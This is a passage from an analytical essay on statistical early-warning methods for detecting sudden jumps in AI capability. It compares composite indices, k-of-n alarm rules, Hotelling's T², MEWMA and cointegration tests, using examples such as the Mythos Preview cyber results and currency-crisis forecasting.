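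On the general index, the same model looked ordinary. *How good is Mythos?*, an essay from May 2026, used public benchmark results and Epoch AI's code to estimate an ECI of 160.35, about 1 month ahead of trend, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed coding benchmark and adding several others raised the estimate to 161.5, or 2 months ahead. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 159.6 that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 156.7 to 164.2, so neither estimate would have set off an alarm. The standard version of GPT-5.5 also looked unremarkable on the index, scoring 158.7, roughly a month behind trend, although it was ahead on cybersecurity.

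The two indices' best estimates for Mythos Preview differ by about six months. The ranges barely overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, the general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, which is an obvious reason to expect a difference. A missing indicator has zero weight, so changes in it cannot affect the index. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

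The choice of benchmarks may also explain why Mythos was well above trend on the AECI. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's scale. Todd also suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up. Mythos could then break Anthropic's own trend without breaking the industry's, and a trend line through the whole industry's record-holders could hide Anthropic's acceleration. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, guessed that comparing Claude with Claude is still the right test, since successive versions share the same relative weaknesses.

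Even a separate cyber index can hide a large jump if its tests are too easy. *How good is Mythos?* also pooled the cyber results available in May, and found Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend and no better than GPT-5.5. Its strongest evidence against a large jump was CyberGym, on which the two models scored 83.1% and 81.8%. A month later, Epoch AI judged that CyberGym was essentially saturated, which would have compressed any difference in their scores. Some of the early comparisons also used a weaker preliminary version of Mythos Preview.

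Even the June index merged skills that may have moved differently. Its benchmarks mostly measured exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. There was no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's partner programme included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Perhaps earlier models would have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for as much searching. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that exploit development had clearly jumped but was unsure about discovery.

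### The case for a single index

Defenders of composite indices can reply that most of what an average discards is noise. Burnham found that no component after the first two stood out from random data. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the benchmarks it contains, although the lowest was 0.46.

Averaging also makes small movements easier to detect. If 41 benchmarks each have independent noise with a standard deviation of s, their average has noise of s/√41, or 0.16s. The gap between two single benchmarks has noise of s√2, or 1.41s, so a change in the gap would have to be about nine times as large as a change in the average to be equally convincing. There are also 820 pairs to watch, and some will diverge by chance.

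This is a strong argument against reacting to every gap between two benchmarks, but it is limited because averaging removes only independent errors. If a developer gives its model an unusually large computing budget on every test, all the scores and their average rise, while the gaps between the scores may hardly change.

The argument from shared variance is less convincing. Shared growth tends to inflate correlations, and Epoch AI points out that this affects benchmarks because many cover models from several years. An alarm depends on whether indicators agree over a few months, and they may agree much less over that period. Even when correlations are very high, the average can hide divergence. If four indicators all have correlations of 0.9 with each other, their average retains 92.5% of the variance in the long run, but it shows no movement in a quarter when capability surges and the other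 three slow enough to cancel it out.

How much an average hides depends on why scores move together. Burnham describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which developers improve many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same benchmark data. An average loses little in the deep world, because skills can hardly separate. In the contingent world, skills move together only as long as developers keep improving all of them, so a company that put most of its effort into automating AI research could break the pattern. Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence.

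### Partial remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to publish the spread beside the index. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the indicators around their average, √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1)). In the invented quarter when capability surges, it is 2, compared with 0 when nothing unusual happens. However, the spread doesn't identify which indicators diverged or in which direction. It is also 2 when capability slumps and everything else speeds up, which calls for a very different response.

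Publishing every residual would supply both. Readers would then have to subtract lasting offsets such as Claude's and judge up to 41 numbers per model, many missing and most noisy. They would also need each benchmark's noise level. Under Epoch AI's current method, a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points when the predicted score is 50%, but only 6 when it is 90%. A 10-point residual is therefore unremarkable at a predicted score of 50% and more notable at 90%.

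Domain scores are a compromise. There are only a handful of them, and each averages out some noise, but they rest on fewer benchmarks than the general index. Epoch AI requires only two per domain, and the result can be imprecise even with about fifteen, as the interval of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview shows. Someone also has to choose the domains before the jump occurs. Epoch AI's cyber analysis appeared two months after Anthropic's announcement, when it was already clear which domain to examine.

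The choice of tests within a domain also matters, as estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models show. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the general ECI in early 2026. Its October estimate on the Cyber ECI, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, was six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months on AISI's own cyber tests. The higher Cyber ECI estimate suggests that the general index understates the lag in hacking, but AISI's range includes four months, so some or all of the difference between Epoch AI's two estimates may come from the tests and models compared.

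## Any-one, k-of-n and average-score alarm rules

When domain scores are published separately, observers still need a rule for when the scores amount to a warning. The simplest rule triggers an alarm when any one indicator crosses its own threshold. A k-of-n rule triggers an alarm when at least k of the n indicators cross theirs. An average-score rule triggers an alarm when the mean of all the indicators crosses a single threshold.

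### Counting triggers

Suppose an observer watches ten indicators, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that exactly j indicators trigger in a quiet quarter is C(10, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(10−j), where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j indicators from ten. The chance that none triggers is 0.95^10, or 59.87%, so the any-one rule gives a false alarm in the other 40.13% of quiet quarters. Exactly one indicator triggers in 31.51% of quiet quarters, so two or more trigger in 8.61%. Exactly two trigger in 7.46%, so three or more trigger in 1.15%.

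The same formula gives the chance of detecting a real change. If each indicator detects it half the time, 0.5 replaces both 0.05 and 0.95.

| Alarm rule | False alarm rate | Chance of catching a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 40.1% | 99.9% |
| Two of ten | 8.6% | 98.9% |
| Three of ten | 1.2% | 94.5% |
| Four of ten | 0.1% | 82.8% |

With quarterly checks, the any-one rule would give a false alarm about every seven or eight months, and the three-of-ten rule about once in 22 years. On these numbers, requiring a second indicator is worthwhile, because it removes almost four-fifths of the false alarms and lowers the detection rate by only one percentage point.

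However, the last column assumes that a real change affects all ten indicators. A jump in hacking ability might affect only one. If that indicator has a 50% chance of triggering and the other nine trigger only by chance, the three-of-ten rule raises an alarm only 4% of the time.

### Averaging the scores

The average of ten independent standardised scores has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. A normal distribution has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so a 5% alarm sounds when the average passes 1.645 × 0.32, or about 0.52. If one indicator is at +3 and the rest are at 0, the average is 0.3 and the alarm does not sound. If all ten are at +0.6, the average is 0.6 and the alarm sounds, although each indicator is well below its own 5% threshold of 1.645.

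For a fair comparison, every rule in the next table has the same false alarm rate, sounding in 5% of quiet quarters. The any-one rule therefore needs a much stricter threshold for each indicator. The last three columns show how often each rule catches a change that raises some indicators by a given number of standard deviations, on top of their usual random variation.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | One indicator rises by 3 | Three rise by 2 | All ten rise by 0.6 |
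|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 2.57 | **68%** | 65% | 22% |
| Two of ten | 1.79 | 26% | **70%** | 33% |
| Three of ten | 1.36 | 17% | 62% | 40% |
| Average | 0.52 | 24% | 60% | **60%** |

The any-one rule suits a large jump in one field, the k-of-n rule does best when a few indicators move together, and the average-score rule suits a small rise everywhere. Someone choosing a rule therefore has to guess how widely the change they fear would show up.

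### What correlation does to the numbers

All these figures assume that the indicators' random errors are independent. If every pair has a correlation of r, the average of n indicators has a standard deviation of √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n). For ten indicators with a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.74 instead of 0.32. Keeping the old threshold of 0.52 would then produce false alarms in 24% of quiet quarters. Restoring the 5% rate requires a threshold of 1.22, which ten indicators at +0.6 would no longer reach.

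Correlation affects counting rules differently because it makes false triggers cluster. More quarters have no false triggers, which reduces false alarms under the any-one rule, but more also have several at once, which increases false alarms under rules that require several triggers. The next table again uses indicators that each have a 5% false alarm rate and a 50% chance of catching the change.

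| Alarm rule | False alarms, correlation 0 | False alarms, correlation 0.5 | Detection, correlation 0 | Detection, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 40.1% | 24.7% | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| Two of ten | 8.6% | 11.5% | 98.9% | 81.8% |
| Three of ten | 1.2% | 6.2% | 94.5% | 72.7% |
| Average, threshold reset | 5.0% | 5.0% | over 99.9% | 71.7% |

The three-of-ten rule now gives more than five times as many false alarms and misses about five times as many real changes. At a correlation of 1, the ten indicators are in effect one indicator, and every rule has a 5% false alarm rate and a 50% chance of detecting a real change.

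The relevant correlation is between the indicators' movements in quiet periods. Epoch AI's figure of 0.73 measures how similarly benchmarks rank models, so it is a poor guide to that correlation.

### The signals approach to currency crises

Economists have tested rules like these on currency crises, in which a currency loses much of its value or a central bank spends much of its foreign reserves defending it. Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo proposed the signals approach in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998). Each indicator, such as exports or the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for price differences between countries), sends a signal when it crosses a threshold. The signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.

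To grade an indicator, the analyst sorts past months into four groups. A is the number of months with a correct signal, B the number with a false signal, C the number with no signal before a crisis, and D the number with no signal and no crisis. The noise-to-signal ratio is:

ω = [B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false alarm rate divided by the share of pre-crisis months in which the indicator signals. A ratio of 1 means that signals are equally common before crises and in quiet times, so they are useless. The analyst picks the threshold that minimizes the ratio.

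*Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky, 2000) compared four ways of combining the signals, using data on 20 countries and 76 currency crises. The first was a plain count. The second gave extreme signals double weight, and the third also counted any indicator that had signalled in the previous eight months. The fourth weighted each signal by 1/ω, where ω is the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio, so a signal from the real exchange rate (ω = 0.2) counted as 5 and one from output (ω = 0.5) counted as 2.

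The weighted sum did best, with an error of 0.86 in the months before currency crises on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The plain count had an error of 0.97, and a forecast that always gave the average crisis rate had an error of 1.01. A crisis followed within two years 10% of the time when the weighted sum was below 1 and 96% of the time when it was above 15.

Kaminsky's formula gives a useless indicator a weight of 1, so the analyst has to remove such indicators by hand, and the same would be true in an AI index. If the signals were independent, the correct weight under probability theory would be the logarithm of 1/ω, which is zero for a useless indicator. Both formulas calculate each indicator's weight separately, so neither prevents double counting.

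Results on new crises were much weaker. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, fitted the model to data up to April 1995 and applied it to the months before and during the Asian crisis of 1997. With the alarm set at an estimated crisis probability of 25%, the model gave warning in only a quarter of pre-crisis months. A crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm, so the alarms were only slightly better than guesswork. Throughout 1996, the estimated risk was below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia, which both had crises in 1997, and above 30% for Brazil, which didn't.

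Kaminsky reported far better results, with Thailand's estimated risk reaching about 100% in 1997. But that version included short-term foreign debt, and Kaminsky noted that the Asian crisis had shown how important such debt could be. Berg and Pattillo argued that only crises that happen after a model is designed test it rigorously enough.

Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, reviewed several models that staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had tracked since 1999. One long-horizon model had beaten guesswork, agency ratings and private analysts' scores, the evidence on another was unclear, and two short-horizon private models had generally done poorly. The signals approach was a core part of the IMF's country risk reviews for more than a decade, according to Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *How to Assess Country Risk*. They tested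 it against newer machine-learning methods, which performed better in most cases. They found that its main limitation is that it performs poorly when the danger lies in a combination of indicators.

Bespalova (2015), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, tested counting rules that used four indicators to predict a crisis one month ahead. With strict thresholds, each indicator had a false alarm rate of 11–12%. The table compares the results with the binomial predictions for independent indicators.

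| Alarm rule | False alarms, predicted | False alarms, actual | Crises caught, predicted | Crises caught, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 37% | 35% | 81% | 75% |
| Two of four | 6% | 15% | 42% | 39% |

Assuming that false signals are independent gives a fair approximation for the any-one rule. For the two-of-four rule, it understates false alarms by more than half, as one would expect if false signals cluster. Two of the four indicators were foreign reserves and the ratio of money to foreign reserves, so a fall in reserves could easily trigger both.

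The thresholds also became less reliable over time. The real exchange rate crossed its strict threshold in 12% of quiet months up to 1995, but in 69% from 1996 onward. AI indicators change much faster than exchange rates, so an alarm rule for them would need frequent checks of its false alarm rate.

### Single thresholds and counted gauges in AI

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use any-one logic. They set separate thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking and automating AI research (the subject of Anthropic's early warning threshold). Reaching any one threshold calls for stronger safeguards, however weak the model is in other areas. This makes sense because a model that can help to cause a pandemic is dangerous even if it is bad at hacking. However, each added threshold makes a false alarm more likely, unless the company raises all the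 thresholds to compensate.

The technology analyst Azeem Azhar uses a counting rule to judge whether the AI investment boom has become a bubble. Nolan (2025), in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*, describes five gauges, each of which can be green, amber or red:

- economic strain, or AI investment relative to the size of the economy
- industry strain, or investment relative to AI revenue
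- revenue momentum
- valuation heat, or how expensive AI companies' shares are
- funding quality

Zero or one red indicator means a boom, two mean caution, and three or more mean a bubble. In November 2025 only industry strain was red, with revenue covering about a sixth of investment. It was red partly because Azhar had replaced forecasts of 2025 revenue with actual figures for the previous twelve months. A change of method like this affects the count of red indicators as much as real news does.

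If each gauge had an independent 5% chance of being red by mistake, three or more would be red only about 0.1% of the time. But these gauges overlap. A surge in investment raises both economic strain and industry strain, while a fall in revenue worsens both industry strain and revenue momentum, so one event could turn two gauges red. The count also ignores any change that doesn't turn a gauge red. In November 2025 it did not reflect that the other four gauges were all getting worse, as an average would have.

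In October 2026 Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Has a Warning System. Here's What It's Saying Now* listed 13 signals that tend to precede a technology bust, seven of which were flashing. That count means little without false alarm rates, even though seven in 13 is a larger share than one red gauge in five. If each signal had a 50% chance of flashing in a healthy boom, independently of the others, seven or more would flash in half of all healthy booms.

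### Choosing k

The best k depends on how much a missed warning costs compared with a false one. Let p be the chance of a real change in a given quarter. Lowering k by one catches more real changes but adds false alarms, and it is worthwhile if:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > ((1 − p)/p) × (increase in false alarm rate / increase in detection rate)

With the same ten independent indicators, switching from two-of-ten to any-one raises the false-alarm rate by 31.5 percentage points and the detection rate by about 1 point. If a real change occurs in one quarter in 20, (1 − p)/p is 19, and the switch is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 610 times as much harm as a false alarm. The two-of-ten rule is best when this ratio of harms is between 32 and 610, and three-of-ten is best when it is between about 2 and 32.

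Correlation between the indicators greatly changes when the any-one rule is best. If the correlation is 0.5, the rule becomes the best choice once a miss is 28 times as bad as a false alarm. A second trigger is weaker confirmation when the indicators share their errors, so waiting for one helps less.

In Bespalova's results, the any-one rule caught 27 more crises than the two-of-four rule but raised 1,248 more false alarms, or about 46 for each extra crisis. Bespalova suggests that governments should accept this trade-off more readily than private investors, because officials can use an early warning to prevent large losses, while investors lose profits each time they react to a false one.

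The harm a false alarm does also depends on the response. If an alarm only leads a developer to rerun some tests, one trigger should be enough. If it delays a major release, requiring two or three triggers is easier to justify. A developer can apply both rules to the same indicators, running a quick check after the first trigger and taking more disruptive steps as more follow.

Past records can make false alarms look more common than they are. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments may avoid a crisis by reacting to a signal. The analyst then counts a successful warning as a false alarm, and so may set k too high.

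## Statistical tests for indicators that stop moving together

An alarm rule that checks each indicator separately, or only their average, can miss a set of ordinary values that rarely occur together. *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) describes the same problem in manufacturing, using a product whose two quality measures have a correlation of −0.94. A customer complains about one lot, although both measures are within their usual limits. Plotting one measure against the other reveals the fault, because the lot lies well outside the narrow band that contains all the good lots.

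### Hotelling's T²

The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced the standard test in 1947, in work on bombsights. His statistic, T², measures how far a set of indicators is from its usual values, taking into account how the indicators normally move together. For two standardised scores x and y with a correlation of r:

T² = (x² − 2rxy + y²)/(1 − r²)

The same quantity can be split into two parts:

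T² = (x + y)²/(2(1 + r)) + (x − y)²/(2(1 − r))

The first part of T² measures joint movement and the second measures the gap between the indicators, each divided by its usual variance. If r is 0.9, the sum of the scores has a variance of 3.8 and the gap has a variance of 0.2. A gap therefore adds 19 times as much to T² as a sum of the same size.

The table shows five invented quarters with a correlation of 0.9. If the scores are normally distributed, T² exceeds 9.2 in 1% of quiet quarters, so 9.2 is the 99% limit.

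| Capability | Compute | Average | T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 2.4 |
| +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | **45.0** |
| +1.5 | 0 | +0.75 | **11.8** |
| 0 | +1.5 | +0.75 | **11.8** |
| +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | 6.6 |

In the second quarter the average is 0, but T² is almost five times the limit. The third and fourth quarters have the same T² because squaring removes the direction of the gap, so anyone who gets an alarm still has to check which indicator is ahead.

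For more than two indicators, T² = x′R⁻¹x, where x is the list of scores and R⁻¹ is the inverse of their correlation table. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, describes how to trace an alarm to its source by recalculating T² without each indicator in turn and seeing how much it falls. In the second quarter above, T² falls from 45 to 2.25 whichever indicator the analyst leaves out. This shows that capability and compute have stopped moving together, but not which of them is abnormal.

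### Slow drifts

T² uses only the latest observation, so it can miss a small gap that lasts for years. The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA) adds a memory. In each period the analyst updates a smoothed list of scores:

zₜ = θxₜ + (1 − θ)zₜ₋₁

The analyst calculates T² for the smoothed values z instead of the raw values x. A smaller smoothing weight θ gives a longer memory, and θ = 1 gives the ordinary T² test. Smoothing cancels much of the noise, so z normally varies less than x, and the calculation therefore multiplies the usual variances by θ/(2 − θ).

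Suppose capability settles at +0.5 and compute at −0.5, again with a correlation of 0.9. Ignoring noise, ordinary T² is 5.0 every quarter and never reaches its limit. With θ = 0.1, the smoothed version is 1.0 in the first quarter, 3.4 in the second, 7.0 in the third and 11.2 in the fourth. The textbook's limit of 8.66 gives one false alarm every 200 observations on average, and the smoothed version passes it in the fourth quarter.

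In simulations from the same chapter, memory speeds up the detection of smaller lasting shifts. For two indicators and a shift with a T² of 1, the average detection delay is 42 observations with ordinary T² and 10.2 with the MEWMA, or about ten and a half years against two and a half with quarterly data. For a larger shift, with a T² of 9, ordinary T² is slightly faster, at 2.2 observations against 2.9.

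The MEWMA's memory can also delay an alarm. If z has drifted in one direction and the indicators suddenly jump in the other, the jump must first cancel the accumulated drift. *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Lowry, Woodall and colleagues, 1992) therefore recommends always running an ordinary T²-type chart alongside the MEWMA.

### Unusual size and unusual pattern

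T² becomes unreliable when there are many highly correlated indicators. Some combinations of them hardly vary at all, and T² divides each combination by its own tiny variance, so trivial noise can set off the alarm. MacGregor and Kourti recommend building the baseline from principal components instead. The analyst takes data from a normal period, keeps the few components that explain most of the variation, and uses them to predict every indicator. Two statistics then describe each new observation. T², calculated from the retained components alone, measures unusual size within the normal pattern. The Q statistic, or squared prediction error, measures departure from that pattern by adding up the squared residuals:

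Q = Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here x̂ᵢ is the value that the retained components predict for indicator i. If two indicators have a correlation of 0.9, the first component is their shared movement, and Q depends only on the gap between them.

| Invented quarter | T² (99% limit 6.6) | Q (99% limit 0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| Both at +1.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Both at +3 | **9.5** | 0 |
| One at +1.5, the other at −1.5 | 0 | **4.5** |

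MacGregor and Kourti tried a closely related method on a simulated plastics reactor in which deposits gradually built up in one section. Both statistics triggered an alarm soon after the fouling began, before laboratory tests of the product would have been available. Two temperatures in the affected section contributed most to Q, and this combination suggested a heat-transfer problem.

The ECI's equation gives a residual for every score, which is most of what a Q statistic for benchmarks would need. An analyst could subtract lasting offsets such as Claude's from the residuals, divide each result by that benchmark's usual noise, square it and add up the squares. However, Q would probably have missed Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability, which the general ECI hardly tests.

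### When a single index has more power

A single index is the better test when the analyst knows what kind of change to expect. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) describes a chart for detecting one specified shift in many variables. This chart reduces to a chart of a single weighted sum. The best weights are proportional to R⁻¹d, where d lists each indicator's expected shift.

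If capability and compute have a correlation of 0.9 and are expected to rise equally, the best weights are equal, which gives the ordinary average. If only capability is expected to rise, the best weights are 1 for capability and −0.9 for compute, which gives the residual used in a simple divergence alarm. A divergence alarm for one known gap is therefore a composite index with a negative weight.

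The next table shows how much sensitivity T² loses by testing for changes in every direction. Each rule gives one false alarm per 200 observations on average, and the index rule responds only to increases. The T² figures come from the simulations in *Multivariate Control Charts*, and the index figures are calculated from the normal distribution.

| Average delay, in observations | Lasting shift with T² of 1 | T² of 4 | T² of 9 |
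|---|---|---|---|
| Single index with the best weights | 17.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| T² on two indicators | 42.0 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| T² on ten indicators | 92.8 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| T² on twenty indicators | 117 | 34.3 | 9.1 |

The index loses this advantage if its weights suit a different change from the one that occurs. For a shift with a T² of 9, an index beats T² on two indicators only if the shift moves the index by at least about 2.5 of its standard deviations. A rise of 1.3 in capability alone has a T² of 9, but it moves the average by only 0.7 standard deviations.

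### Spurious regression

These tests assume that indicators vary around a fixed level in quiet times. Growth rates may fit that assumption, but the levels of most AI indicators keep rising, which inflates the correlations between them. If two unrelated indicators each rise by one unit a quarter, with independent noise with a standard deviation of one unit, their correlation over nine quarters will be about 0.88.

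Removing a straight trend doesn't always solve the problem, because a series can also follow a random walk, which adds a new random step to its previous value in every period. The effect of each step is permanent. The econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed in 1974 that regressing one random walk on an unrelated one tends to produce a close fit and apparently significant coefficients, a problem known as spurious regression. A divergence alarm that uses such a regression as its baseline will eventually sound because the two series have drifted apart, even though they were never related.

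### Cointegration

Two wandering series have a lasting relation, called cointegration, if some combination of them, such as y − βx, keeps returning to a stable level. In *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, Engle and Granger (1987) developed a method for finding and using such relations.

1. Check that each series wanders while its changes from one period to the next vary around a stable level.
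2. Fit yₜ = α + βxₜ + uₜ by least squares. The residual uₜ is the gap between y and the value that x predicts.
3. Test whether the gap tends to close by fitting Δuₜ = −φuₜ₋₁ + b₁Δuₜ₋₁ + … + eₜ, where Δ means the change since the previous period. If φ is zero, the gap wanders and the series are not cointegrated.
4. If the gap does tend to close, fit the error-correction form, Δyₜ = −γuₜ₋₁ + (effects of recent changes in x and y) + eₜ. Here γ is the share of the previous period's gap that y closes in one period.

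Ordinary significance tests in step 3 find cointegration too often, partly because step 2 fits the line that makes the gap look as stable as possible. For two series and 100 observations, the estimate of φ must be about 3.17 times its standard error to pass at the 5% level.

Engle and Granger found that consumption and income in the United States were cointegrated between 1947 and 1981, and that consumption closed about 14% of the gap each quarter. They did not find cointegration between monthly wages and prices from the 1950s to the 1970s. For a cointegrated pair, an alarm could sound when the gap is unusually wide or stops closing.

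Step 3 assumes that one relation holds throughout the record. If the relation shifted partway through, the gap may appear to wander, and the test may miss a real connection. Allan Gregory and Bruce Hansen's 1996 test allows for one break at an unknown date. For each date in roughly the middle 70% of the record, the analyst lets α, or both α and β, change at that date and repeats step 3. The analyst then compares the strongest result with a stricter critical value, because trying many dates makes a strong result more likely to occur by chance.

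The Gregory–Hansen test has limited use as an alarm. It tests for cointegration while allowing for a break in the relation, so two indicators whose relation never changed can also test positive. It also excludes possible break dates near the end of the record, where a new break would be.

### The small-sample problem in AI

All these methods need a long, stable baseline. *Multivariate Control Charts* advises collecting at least 25 groups of observations to monitor one variable, and more to monitor several. MacGregor and Kourti say their batch method usually needs more than 50 good batches. The current era of AI spans nine quarters, and not all of them may have been stable. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled during this period.

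With so few observations, the correlation itself is uncertain. If nine quarters give a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.98. The T² limit has to rise to allow for this:

| Quarters in the baseline | 99% limit, two indicators | 99% limit, five indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 24.2 | 172 |
| 25 | 12.3 | 25.6 |
| 50 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
| Correlations known exactly | 9.2 | 15.1 |

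With a nine-quarter baseline, a T² limit of 9.2 would give false alarms in about 8% of quiet quarters instead of 1%. With the correct limit, two closely related indicators can still detect a large break. At a measured correlation of 0.9, the gap between them would have to reach 2.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, compared with 1.4 if the correlation were known exactly. Five indicators are close to useless with so short a baseline, and T² can't be calculated for nine or more because nine observations are too few to invert the correlation table.

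Tests for cointegration need even more data. In one of Engle and Granger's simulations, each pair of series was cointegrated and had 100 observations, the equivalent of 25 years of quarterly data. The test they recommend detected the relation only 31% of the time when a fifth of the gap closed each period, and 11% of the time when a tenth did. In a second simulation with a different pattern of lags, the figures were 90% and 61%.

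Checking more often helps less than it seems to, because neighbouring readings are similar. If monthly readings have a correlation of 0.8 with the previous month's, 27 of them give about as much information about the average as three independent readings. Bersimis and colleagues also warn that this kind of correlation can cause false signals. They mention self-starting charts, which suit slow production because monitoring can begin without a long record. For AI, however, a gradual acceleration could become part of the chart's constantly updated baseline before it triggers an alarm.

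The standard tests are also designed for evenly spaced observations, but the capability record changes only when a developer releases a better model. If a release slips from 30 June to 1 July, one quarter shows a slump and the next shows a jump, even though the underlying pace hasn't changed. The analyst can adjust the MEWMA to discount past observations according to their age, but that doesn't remove the jumps.

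Secrecy about training compute weakens the test further. Suppose capability and true compute have a correlation of 0.9, but outsiders' estimates of compute contain random errors with half the variance of true compute. The measured correlation falls to 0.73. For a quarter in which one indicator is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the other is 1.5 below, T² then falls from 45 to 17, below the nine-quarter limit of 24.2.

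The relation between indicators may also drift for ordinary reasons. Cointegration requires something that pulls the series back together. Compute and revenue are plausibly cointegrated, since developers can't keep spending more than they earn or raise from investors. Capability and compute are less likely to be, because researchers don't forget a better training method, so the capability it adds at a given level of compute is permanent. If such advances come irregularly, the gap wanders and the series are not cointegrated, even though more compute still improves models. Engle and Granger's critical values also don't account for steady trends, which most AI indicators have.

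It therefore makes more sense to test growth rates than levels for capability and compute. A single better method would appear as a temporary residual, while a lasting acceleration would appear as a run of positive residuals, which the MEWMA is designed to detect.

Quarterly data provide too few observations, but with benchmarks each model can count as one. Ho and colleagues had 179 models, but most of the possible scores were missing, and models from the same developer are not independent. Principal component methods can handle some missing data, so a Q statistic on benchmark residuals is probably the most practical of these tests for AI at present. Its false alarm rate would have to be estimated from trials on past models, because the limits used for factory data assume a stable process, unlike AI development.

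## The expected relation between compute and capability

A divergence alarm for compute and capability needs a baseline that predicts a model's capability from its training compute and release date. The baseline takes the effect of compute from scaling laws, which are equations relating a model's performance to the resources used to train it, and the effect of release date from the trend in algorithmic efficiency.

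### Scaling laws and what they leave out

The first scaling laws for language models described pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They measured performance by loss, which falls as the predictions improve. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and compute grew. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this equation:

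L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are fitted constants. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data.

Kaplan's team favoured larger models, but Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. With 100 times more compute, a developer should therefore use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this correction had the same effect as 3.7 times more compute at the scale of a typical notable model in 2023. A baseline built on the earlier law would have shown a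 divergence when developers had only divided their compute better between parameters and data.

Developers now follow pretraining with a large amount of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that RL follows an S-shaped curve:

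R = R₀ + (M − R₀)/(1 + (F_mid/F)^s)

Here R is the share of tasks the model passes, R₀ is its starting value, M is its ceiling and F is the RL compute. F_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. Different training methods have different ceilings. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. On the fitted curve, no amount of compute would take the old method to 0.55, so this improvement can't be expressed as a multiple of compute.

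Forecasts from RL curves are also not dependable enough for a baseline. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Their extrapolations were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. A tenfold increase in compute between models is well beyond that range.

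Developers can also spend more compute when a model is in use, for example by letting it reason for longer. This raises the model's score but not its training compute, so the gain looks unexplained if the baseline includes only training compute. Counting chips only partly solves this problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

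### The efficiency trend

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the growth in capability that compute doesn't explain (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known early estimate. Using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold fall each year. However, the method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any time. If those with the most compute also have the best techniques,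 the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho acknowledged an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate of algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower.

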